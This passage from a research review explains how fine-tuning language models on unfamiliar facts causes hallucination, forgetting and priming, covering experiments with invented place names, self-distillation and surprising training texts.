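|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known facts | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known facts | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown facts | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

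The model that learned only unknown facts failed nearly half the questions it had answered correctly under every prompt before training, even though no training example contradicted those answers. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that Gekhman and colleagues had left out of the training data, such as who founded an organisation or who wrote a book. It fell by up to 6 points on these, compared with up to 14 on the kinds of question in the training data.

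### Kinds of fact with no familiar examples

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, so the age of PaLM 2-S does not matter much for the main result. In the smallest of these models, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed steady when they left the unknown facts out. They attribute much of the drop to overlap between new names and names the model already knows.

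The distribution of unknown facts also matters, which the linear formula does not account for. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on biographies of 2,000 of them, then used half of those 2,000 for fine-tuning questions with known answers and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people were unknown to the model.

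When all the birth-year questions in the training data were about people the model did not know, its accuracy on the birth years of the test people fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact, for which the training data still used known people, fell by at most about three points. Dang and colleagues found similar results when they made the same change to each of the other kinds of fact in turn.

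They then tried smaller numbers of unknown people. When the training data also had questions of the same kind about known people, accuracy fell only gradually at first. Without those questions, even a few unknown people caused a severe drop. So a mostly familiar training set can still greatly reduce accuracy if everything it contains about, say, birth years is new. Dang and colleagues found the same on real facts from EntityQuestions. When all the training facts of one kind were unknown, accuracy fell by 36.9% on average for that kind and by 3.3% for the other trained kinds.

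These runs lasted only three passes, so early stopping looks less safe here than it did with PaLM 2-S. Model size may explain part of the difference. Gekhman and colleagues also chose the best stopping point for each training set, while Dang and colleagues trained for a fixed time.

The harm spread mainly to questions with similar wording. In a further experiment, the model had to use a fact in a short piece of reasoning, such as working out whether somebody's birth year was odd. Training on people the model did not know cut accuracy by 25.6% on questions in the trained form. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions that asked something different in nearly the same words, such as whether the year was even, but by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. This is consistent with Ren's formula, though a person would expect two questions with the same meaning to be affected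 equally.

Dang and colleagues also looked at attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier word. After training on unknown facts, the model drew less on the person's name as it began its answer. A penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original values prevented much of the damage, so weaker attention to names is probably part of the cause.

### Confident answers about strangers

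In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network from scratch on biographies of invented people. At first it learned only how common each birthplace, employer and other attribute was. Its predictions about people outside its training data were then about as good as possible for a model with no information about them. For example, such a model could favour the most common cities when predicting a birthplace, without being confident in any of them. As soon as the network began to learn facts about individuals, it also became overconfident about people outside its training data, though still less confident than it was about the people in it.

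This overconfidence arose in pretraining, so it isn't peculiar to fine-tuning on new facts. It makes new facts harder to learn, because the model starts out confident in wrong answers. When Zucchet and colleagues then trained the model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. PaLM 2-S had trained for a similar number of steps at early stopping, with little damage. Steps are hard to compare across such different experiments, but early stopping can't protect a model's old knowledge if the model loses it before learning the new facts.

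Complementary learning systems theory predicts that mixing old examples into the training data, known as replay, should help. Replay reduced the final loss of old knowledge and helped the model recover, but did not prevent the first collapse. The timing of the old examples may matter. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, then on a batch of known facts that made up a fifth of the data. This model did better than one that received the same facts in random order, and came close to one trained only on known facts.

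The two studies disagree about where the damage occurs. Zucchet and colleagues found that their model's attention hardly changed during fine-tuning, and they reproduced the collapse in a network with no attention layers. They concluded that the collapse happens in the feed-forward layers, where such models seem to store most of their facts.

Users are more likely to notice a change in which questions the model answers. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used rank-1 adapters to train the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on between one and 3,000 facts it did not know. Before this training, the model declined to answer 3,189 of their 21,036 questions, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". After training on a single new fact, it declined only 758, and after training on ten or more, it almost never declined.

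The model probably stopped refusing because every training example gave an answer, whether or not the fact was new. This would explain why refusals fell to zero when Pletenev and colleagues added ten highly known facts to the single new one.

After training on ten new facts, the model also gave fewer than half as many different answers as before. It answered "Alençon", a town in Normandy, 9,393 times, while the original model gave its most common answer, "Animalia", 661 times. With 100 or more new facts, the answers were about as varied as the original model's, so this loss of variety seems to come from very small training sets.

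### Teaching a model to decline

If the trouble is that the training examples always give an answer, one remedy is to replace some of the answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this for every unknown question in a training set where the model did not know the answers to half the questions. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and it was still 61.8% after full training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping, so it got about 36% of all the questions right, compared with 43% for the model that always answered. It must have responded "I don't know" to some questions it could have answered correctly.

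Filtering out unknown facts is harder in ordinary fine-tuning data, where one long answer may mix familiar claims with unfamiliar ones. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) filtered claim by claim. They took 3,468 prompts and answers from a crowdsourced collection and had another model split the answers into separate claims and write five questions about each. They then removed the claims that Qwen 3 4B, the model they meant to train, couldn't recall consistently, which were about a fifth of the factual claims. If too little of an answer remained, they replaced the whole answer with a refusal.

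The filtered model was then asked for biographies of 500 people. Evidence from Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% for the model given ordinary fine-tuning. But the filtered model refused 252 of the requests, while the ordinary model refused 4, and it made only 2,561 supported claims, compared with 5,061. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model made things up. For a user who can't check the answers, the higher accuracy may be worth getting much less information.

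Becker and colleagues also directly varied the share of known claims in the training answers. When all the claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported. The figure was 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. This looks more like a threshold than the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found. All three training sets contained the same 302 refusals, but the model trained only on known claims refused to write 214 biographies, while the other two refused 13 and 4. Examples of refusing seem to work only if the other examples don't teach the model to state things it doesn't know.

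### Learning facts or learning to use them

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. This resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis of Chunting Zhou and colleagues, which holds that fine-tuning mostly teaches a style or format for talking to users. Zhou and colleagues produced a competent assistant by fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 good examples.

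Fine-tuning seems to do more than teach the question-and-answer format. All the training sets shared that format, yet the highly known facts didn't give the best results. At early stopping, the model trained on them got 60.1% of the maybe known test questions right, while the model trained on maybe known facts got 69.9%. Practice on facts that a model recalls unreliably seems to make it better at recalling other facts of that sort.

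Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, found something similar when they trained Qwen2-7B only on facts graded "maybe known" and then graded its knowledge again. About 31% of the weakly known facts moved to a higher grade, though none were in the training data, compared with only about 3% of the unknown facts. Li and colleagues suggest that the model inferred some answers from related facts. Better recall is a simpler explanation, and it fits the large gap between weakly known and unknown facts. However, 21% of the highly known facts dropped at least one grade. Some facts change grade by chance between tests, but repeating the test on the model without this training indicated that chance couldn't explain most of the changes after training.

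Fine-tuning can also teach new facts. PaLM 2-S eventually learned all the new facts it was trained on, and Pletenev and colleagues' tiny adapters learned up to 500 almost perfectly. The claim that fine-tuning "mainly teaches a model to use what it knows" is a fair description of a short run on mixed data, but not of what fine-tuning can do in general.

The slow learning is harder to reconcile with the idea that material which fits a schema is easy to store. Tse and colleagues' rats learned where a new flavour was after one trial because they already knew the arena. PaLM 2-S had also learned a great deal about places, and which county contains Benedict is about as arbitrary as which sand well contains banana, yet the model still needed many passes. McClelland's work offers a partial explanation. Information about other towns could establish that Benedict is in some county, but not which one,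 and the model had no hippocampus to store that detail. The rats also had only two new pairs to learn, while the model had thousands of new facts.

### Damage without clear distortion

Of the four questions, these experiments answer the one about damage most clearly. Learning unknown facts makes a model fail questions it used to get right, and the comparison with known facts rules out most other explanations. It is less clear whether the old facts are gone. Gekhman and colleagues did not distinguish between answers the model had forgotten and answers it still stored but no longer gave. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that much of the knowledge survives, because training on a late batch of known facts improved answers about people who were not in the batch, and even about kinds of fact that the batch left out.

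There is also evidence of over-extension, in which a model applies what it learned where it doesn't belong. The evidence comes from the model's wrong answers, because accuracy scores alone can't separate over-extension from damage. In one of Pletenev and colleagues' runs, 802 highly known facts became unknown after the model learned 500 new ones. In 23% of these cases, the model over-extended, giving an answer that belonged to one of the new facts. The other cases might be over-extension, interference or both.

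There is little evidence on whether fine-tuned models store new facts accurately. Gekhman et al. and Pletenev et al. tested the new facts with the same questions they had used in training. Zucchet et al. used new wordings, and their model eventually passed, but they tested only simple biographical details. None of these tests would show whether a model that has learned to answer "Hubbard County" when asked where Benedict is could also name the state.

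These experiments can't show whether the model altered the new facts to fit an old concept. The grades measure whether a model knows a fact, not how well the fact fits its concepts, so they count a suggestive error the same as a random one. For example, "Belmopan" is a suggestive wrong answer for the capital of Toledo District because it is the capital of Belize, the country that contains the district. That error also appeared before any fine-tuning. Most of the facts are too arbitrary to distort in an interesting way. Nothing in the concept of a town favours one county over another, whereas a child's belief that the ground is flat affects how the child understands "the Earth is round".

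## Invented city names and the forgetting of real ones

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for why learning new facts damages old ones.

The first is habit. Every training example rewards the model for giving an answer, even on subjects its earlier training didn't cover, so it may learn to give a plausible answer whether or not it has stored the fact. The second is limited capacity. If a network already stores nearly as much as its size allows, new facts have to displace old ones. The third is interference. A model represents similar things with similar activations, so a weight change that adds a fact about one of them also changes its answers about the others.

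If habit causes the harm, the harm should be about the same whatever the new facts are about. If the model is short of capacity, the harm should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every sort. If interference is the cause, the harm should depend on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones.

### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

To tell these apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and varied only their names. For name-like places, they split real place names into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads, and recombined them, so Bergamo and Pasadena gave "Bergadena". Other places got random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place a real country at random and always asked which country it was in. Qwen 2.5-1.5B learned all of these facts, whether there were 1,000 or 1,000,000.

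Fine-tuning on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points from its peak, while fine-tuning on identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, regardless of how many there were. Changing the answers made little difference, since when the countries were also invented names or random labels, a million name-like places lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points and a million identifiers by about 4.

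A habit of answering can't explain this gap, because both versions rewarded the model equally often for answering questions about unknown places. It is still a good explanation for why Pletenev and colleagues' model stopped declining to answer.

Capacity can't explain it either. A model that has just stored a million identifiers with little loss was not full, and there is no obvious reason why Bergadena should take up more room than an identifier. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that capacity does matter for small models with very long pretraining. A model with 6 million weights, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve without that loss.

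The comparison may be flawed because identifiers differ from names in more than their resemblance to cities. They all begin with "Loc_", for example, and the model might use that prefix alone to keep them apart from everything else. Kaplan and colleagues therefore made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with tokens from identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations for each kind of name and those for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

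| New places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple classifier trained to recognise cities from the model's activations ranked the four kinds in the same order. It gave the identifiers a 29% probability of being cities, the name-like places 71%, and real cities 91%. So the model represented Bergadena as something like a city before it learned where Bergadena was. Four points from one small model can't establish the shape of the relationship, but the steady increase makes the "Loc_" cue an unlikely explanation.

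Fine-tuning also changed how the model represented the subjects of the old facts. Kaplan and colleagues measured this drift in a middle layer as one minus the cosine similarity between the activations before and after training. Drift reached about 5% during the first pass through the data for both kinds of new place, probably because the model was learning the question format. It then stayed at that level when the new places had identifiers, but rose to about 11% when they had name-like labels. On average, the representations of the old subjects moved away from those of the invented places, so the model was not simply merging real cities such as Milan with invented ones such as Bergadena.

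### Facts stored as keys and answers

Why should resemblance matter so much? Kaplan and colleagues answer with a simplified model of memory from Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. In it, a single table of weights, $W$, stores all the facts. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector of activations that represents it, and each possible answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$. Storing a fact means adding the product of its answer and its key to the table:

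$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top$$

where $f(x)$ is the right answer for $x$. To recall a fact, the network multiplies $W$ by the subject's key and compares the result with each answer's direction. This gives every answer a score, $s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$, and the highest score wins.

If all the keys were perpendicular, no fact could affect another, but at most $d$ keys can be perpendicular to each other when each key has $d$ numbers. Nichani and colleagues prove that the table can hold far more facts, roughly in proportion to its $d^2$ entries, if the keys point in random directions and overlap a little. Overlap therefore helps give a network its large capacity, so the second and third explanations are less separate than they look.

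Now suppose that fine-tuning teaches the model a new fact with key $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$. The usual loss is $-\log p_a$, where $p_a$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The slope of this loss with respect to the score of answer $y$ is $p_y - 1$ if $y$ is the right answer and $p_y$ otherwise. One gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the table by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar u)\,k_{\text{new}}^\top, \qquad \bar u = \sum_y p_y u_y$$

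This is a rank-one update, because every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of the same key. Multiplying it by the key of an old subject shows how much the old subject's scores change:

$$u_y^\top \Delta W\,k_{\text{old}} = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a - \bar u\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The first pair of angle brackets measures how strongly the new fact pushes answer $y$ up or down, and this value shrinks as the model learns the fact. The old subject appears only in the second pair, which is the overlap between the two keys. Ren's formula for a gradient step also multiplies a prediction gap by a similarity.

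In a small example with invented numbers, the keys are (1, 0) for Milan, (0.8, 0.6) for Bergadena and (0.1, 0.995) for the identifier. All three have length 1. Milan's overlap is 0.8 with Bergadena and 0.1 with the identifier. The only possible answers are Italy and Greece, and Milan starts with a score of 3 for Italy and 1 for Greece.

Bergadena's key is close to Milan's, so its starting scores are 2.4 for Italy and 0.8 for Greece, and the model wrongly places it in Italy. Suppose training the model to place Bergadena in Greece raises its score for Greece by a total of 2, to 2.8, and lowers its score for Italy by the same amount, to 0.4. Milan's scores then shift in the same directions by 0.8 times as much, or 1.6. If the model is instead trained to place the identifier in Greece, with equally large changes to the identifier's scores, Milan's scores shift by only 0.2.

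| Milan's scores | Italy | Greece | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 1.0 | Italy |
| After learning about Bergadena | 1.4 | 2.6 | Greece |
| After learning about the identifier | 2.8 | 1.2 | Italy |

In real fine-tuning, thousands of smaller pushes towards different countries partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance that what remains is enough to change an old answer:

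$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_{\text{new facts}} \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle^2$$

Here $m$ is the lead of the right answer before training, which was 2 for Milan, and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting should rise with the number of new facts and with their overlap, and facts with a small lead should be forgotten first. The last prediction fits another of the paper's results, that accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts the model had recalled only some of the time, compared with about 13 on facts it had recalled reliably.

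The formula predicts less well if we use the measured similarities as the overlaps. $S$ is then about 200,000 for a million identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places, so the identifiers should cause more forgetting. But the loss is at most 4 points with the identifiers and 10.3 points with the names. One likely reason is that activations share a large common component, which raises every cosine, while the pushes through it mostly cancel when the new answers are spread evenly over many countries. The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed, which the drift measurements contradict, and that no two new facts have the same answer. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and it gives the right order for their graded names.

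### Freezing weights and copying an earlier self

If learning new facts causes the damage, one remedy is to stop the model learning them. Kaplan and colleagues returned to real facts, half of them already known to the model, and froze some of its weights during training. They also tried self-distillation, which uses an earlier copy of the model to constrain training, and several methods that limit changes to the weights.

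| Method | New facts learned | Old facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Larger penalty on weights that matter for known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Low-rank adapter, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |

Measured from the peak, self-distillation cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2. Training only the attention layers preserved nearly all the old facts and still taught the model the question format, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. This suits a developer who wants to teach a style and would prefer that the model ignore any facts in the examples. But in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, training all the attention layers did not protect the old facts, and Kaplan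 and colleagues had to restrict training to one type of weight matrix within those layers.

For self-distillation, they first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}\right)$$

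The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the teacher's, and $\lambda$, normally 1, is the weight given to that divergence.

A model can learn new answers while staying close to a teacher that doesn't know them. Leaving aside a temperature setting that sharpens the probabilities, the sum of the two terms with $\lambda = 1$ is lowest when the model's probability for the right answer is halfway between the teacher's and 100%. If the teacher gives Greece 17% for Bergadena, as the scores in the example imply, the lowest sum is at 58%, which is enough to make Greece the model's top answer. Milan would then score about 2.2 for Italy and 1.8 for Greece, so the model would still place it in Italy. In the earlier version of the example, training had continued until Greece reached 92%, and ordinary fine-tuning would keep pushing it towards 100%.

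A penalty on the weights works less well because it limits harmless changes along with harmful ones. In the example, learning about Bergadena and learning about the identifier change the weights by the same amount, since both keys have length 1 and the size of $\Delta W$ doesn't depend on any old key. Only one of these changes harms Milan, but a penalty strong enough to prevent that harm also restricts the other. When Kaplan and colleagues strengthened the penalty on important weights, accuracy on old facts rose to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

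Only a small part of the output seems to matter. Restricting the KL term to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked as well as using the whole vocabulary, while restricting it to 76 random tokens worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning. For a question about Milan, the most probable tokens would include the names of other candidate countries.

Other experiments also favour limiting changes in outputs. Marek and colleagues had a model generate ordinary text before training, then penalised changes in its predictions on that text. This almost eliminated the loss of general knowledge when they taught a small Llama model a language for designing computer chips. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted forgetting across the training methods it tested. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports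 a correlation of only 0.52, so KL divergence is an imperfect guide. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the current model as its own teacher, instead of an earlier copy, by showing it a worked answer in the prompt. It also reports less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning.

With self-distillation, the developer has to run a second copy of the model during training, and the model takes somewhat longer to learn new facts. Larger values of $\lambda$ protect old facts better but slow learning further. Using a copy frozen before any fine-tuning as the teacher gave the worst results, perhaps because it made it harder for the model to learn the question format.

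Kaplan and colleagues also trained on more typical data, 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. Accuracy on 229 known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 when they trained only the attention layers. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy had risen before it fell, so it ended only 2.6 points below where it started. An automatic judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers 50.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training. The score varied by a point or two between runs, so the first two figures are too close to tell apart.

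### Forgotten or only blocked

A model that answers "Greece" for Milan may still have stored the fact that Milan is in Italy. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this kind of forgetting with invented people. Their model had learned facts about 100,000 people and could answer questions about them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the old ones fell to about 10%. When they briefly retrained it on half of the old questions, its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. Even when they did this after the fine-tuning had finished, accuracy returned to 96%. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them.

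Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a small network recovered some forgotten facts without retraining on old material. They trained the network on two groups of invented people, drawing each group's hometowns, employers and other details from a separate list. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group's details collapsed, partly recovered as the network learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

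Their explanation uses the same kind of memory. All the keys share a component, so early training pushes every old fact towards the second list at once. This hides the first group's answers but leaves those facts in much the same positions relative to one another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shared push interferes, and training reverses it. Pushes between particular pairs of similar keys keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

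Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model, and removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts, whereas removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Removing the strongest direction also made the model lose some of the new facts.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, draw a similar distinction for concepts. Training may rotate a concept's direction so that later layers no longer read it correctly, which adjusting those layers can repair. It may also crowd the concept together with others, so that later layers cannot recover what was lost. In their simplified model, concepts that the new task doesn't use are safe, and the worst damage occurs when the old and new tasks use a concept in conflicting ways.

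Blocked recall is also common in models without recent fine-tuning on new facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) attributes more than 70% of the factual errors made by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to facts the model has stored but fails to recall.

Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of their model's errors may be failures of recall, but they did not try to recover the lost facts. Two details suggest that some of the damage went beyond recall. First, their new places were spread evenly over the same countries as the real ones, and when Palit and colleagues spread new answers evenly over the old lists, they saw only the slow decline. Second, the old subjects changed position relative to one another. The similarity between pairs of them shifted by about 0.07 on average under ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 0.02 under self-distillation.

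### New facts that fit an old concept

These results are in tension with the idea that material which fits a schema is easy to store and does little harm. Bergadena fits the concept of a city much better than a random identifier does, yet it did much more damage, probably because its country did not fit. The name may suggest Italy or Spain, but the training data assigned it a country at random. That makes Bergadena more like McClelland's penguin, a bird without one of the usual traits, than like his trout. Giving each invented city a country that suits its name would test this explanation, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't try it.

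The closest evidence comes from Palit and colleagues, who taught OLMo the manufacturers of real products, where the kind of product gives a clue to the maker, and facts about invented people, where there is no such clue. The model learned the product facts faster, as a schema account would predict. But the old facts never recovered on their own, apparently because the common push kept helping the model with the new ones. A good fit with existing concepts may therefore speed up learning without protecting what the model already knows.

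The tests with invented places used one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one kind of fact, though self-distillation also reduced forgetting in models with 7 and 8 billion. Each fact was also isolated, since knowing which country Bergadena is in implies nothing about where any other place is. These experiments therefore can't show what happens when a new fact contradicts an organised body of knowledge.

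In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied that case by arranging 2,048 items in rings. They trained a small network on statements about which item lies one to four places from another, in either direction. The network's activations for the items also formed rings, and it could work out relations not stated in the training data. Nishi and colleagues then gave an item a false neighbour using knowledge editing, which calculates a change to the weights to replace one chosen fact.

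A false neighbour one place away from the true one reduced accuracy by about 2 points, even in a separate ring that the edit was supposed to leave alone. Two places away, the loss was 67 points, and at three or four it was 75. Accuracy on relations the network had to infer fell by about as much. To measure the damage to the rings, Nishi and colleagues compared the distances between all pairs of items before and after an edit:

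$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}\rVert}{\lVert D_{\text{before}}\rVert}$$

Each $D$ is a table of those distances. Across a set of edits meant to correct the network's mistakes, this distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much accuracy fell ($r^2 = 0.905$). They call the effect representation shattering.

Llama 3 8B also represents the months of the year in a ring. Nishi and colleagues edited 36 false statements into the model, such as that August comes eight months after January. When the false answers were further from the true ones, the ring became more distorted and the model did worse on a general reasoning test. In both networks, a small contradiction did less damage than a large one, as we would expect if fit with existing concepts matters. But knowledge editing forces a change into a few layers at once, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same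 false statements might distort the ring less.

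## One surprising sentence that spreads to unrelated answers

Ordinary fine-tuning on a single odd text can change a model's answers about things the text never mentions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a PaLM 2 model on a short passage about hurricanes that ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water. It described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The researchers call this priming, a psychological term for how encountering one thing affects people's responses to something related soon afterwards.

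### Ordinary, odd and scrambled texts

They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, another Google model, to write 1,320 short texts. Each text ends with one of twelve keywords, which belong to four themes: colours (such as vermilion), places (Tajikistan), jobs (teacher) and foods (haggis). Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of eleven categories that range from true facts through fantasy and falsehood to scrambled words. One true text ends with the fact that most American states require teachers to have a bachelor's degree. In one false text, a compass measures the temperature of a geyser, and its needle points to the nearest haggis.

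Sun and colleagues inserted each surprising text while training the model on either Alpaca's instructions and answers or Wikipedia. The text replaced one of the eight examples in each minibatch, for 20 consecutive minibatches with Alpaca and 40 with Wikipedia. They then tested the model and started again with the next text, so a full test of one model took 1,320 separate runs. They tested PaLM 2, Gemma 2B and Llama 7B, all small by current standards.

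### Two scores

Both scores compare the probability of the keyword $k$ before and after training. The memorisation score uses the words that came before the keyword in the training text, $c$. The priming score uses a set of other prompts on the same theme, $t$, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and averages the results:

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k\mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(k\mid c)} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{prime}} = \underset{t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k\mid t)}{P_{\text{before}}(k\mid t)}$$

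A score of 1 means that training made no difference. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Probability of "vermilion" after | Before training | After training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training text about joy | 0.001% | 90% | 90,000 |
| A prompt about sand | 0.01% | 2% | 200 |
| A prompt about polluted water | 0.02% | 3% | 150 |
| A prompt about skin | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The memorisation score is 90,000, and the priming score, which is the average of the last three ratios, is 150. A ratio can make a small change look large. This model would still name another colour at least 97% of the time. But some of the real changes were large enough for the keyword to replace an answer the model had been confident of, such as grey for the colour of sand.

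A rare word's probability also starts lower and so has more room to rise, which could distort comparisons between "vermilion" and "purple". This can't affect comparisons between two texts that end in "vermilion", because the word's starting probability on the test prompts is the same for both.

### Surprise before training predicts the spread

Sun and colleagues took eight measurements of each text before training, including its length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword given the rest of the text. Texts usually caused priming when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held among texts that shared a keyword, and in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. A developer could therefore check a text for this risk before training on it.

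The relationship appeared after the model had seen a text only three times, spaced 20 minibatches apart. When the model learned two texts on different themes at once, each caused as much priming as it did when learned alone.

The spread was much weaker outside the keyword's theme. After learning about joy and vermilion, the model became only slightly more likely to output "vermilion" for prompts about countries or jobs. In terms of Rumelhart's slots, it put the word in the right slot, colour, but did not limit it to joy.

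Surprise may matter because an improbable word takes more learning. Training has to raise a word's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 2.2 to bring its probability from one in ten to 50%, by 6.9 if it starts at one in a thousand, and by 11.5 if it starts at one in 100,000. A larger change should affect unrelated answers more, though this arithmetic doesn't explain a threshold at one in a thousand. Sun and colleagues tested the idea by following the first five training steps. In PaLM 2, the texts whose memorisation scores rose most also tended to produce the largest rises in priming. In Gemma and Llama they did not, and Sun and colleagues say they still don't understand the mechanism.

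The researchers also tried putting each text in PaLM 2's prompt, introduced as a strange but true story, instead of training the model on it. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker this way, so the link seems to depend largely on changing the weights.

### Absurd facts and scrambled ones

*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. They invented five absurd facts and taught them one at a time to PaLM 8B, an older Google model, using 200 rewordings of each. One was that mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a "space toilet". The model then gave 79 as an answer to questions about how fast mammals run, how far they travelled and how much DNA they have.

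Each absurd fact had an ordinary version that used the same keywords sensibly and a scrambled version that jumbled them. Both versions caused significantly less priming than the absurd fact, and the model forgot them much sooner. After seeing an absurd fact only ten times, the model could still predict some of its keywords 10,000 steps later.

In both studies, absurd texts spread more than ordinary ones, but the results for scrambled text are harder to reconcile. Its keywords are very hard to predict, so based on the 2025 relationship alone, scrambled text should cause a lot of priming. The results don't directly contradict each other, because scrambled texts are only one of the later study's eleven categories, and the overall correlation could hold even if they were an exception. The earlier result is based on five facts and three test prompts.

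Both results could be right under Ren's formula, which multiplies the prediction gap by the similarity between prompts. The passage about joy has "associated with the color" just before "vermilion", which resembles a prompt about the colour of sand. One scrambled text has "the hurricane" before "vermilion", and a model that learns to say "vermilion" after "hurricane" has learned little about colours. The gap is large in both cases, but only the passage about joy is similar to the test prompts. An ordinary text may be just as similar to them, but it leaves hardly any gap. If so, surprise matters only when combined with the kind of key overlap that made Bergadena harmful, which neither study measured.

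Training on scrambled text may also lower the scores of different words. A model might give "yellow" a probability of 95% after "The primary color of a ripe banana is", but spread its probability over thousands of words after a jumble. "Vermilion" could be equally improbable in both places. But training the model to predict "vermilion" lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability, so nearly all of the decrease falls on "yellow" in the banana sentence, while in the jumble it is spread thinly over many words.

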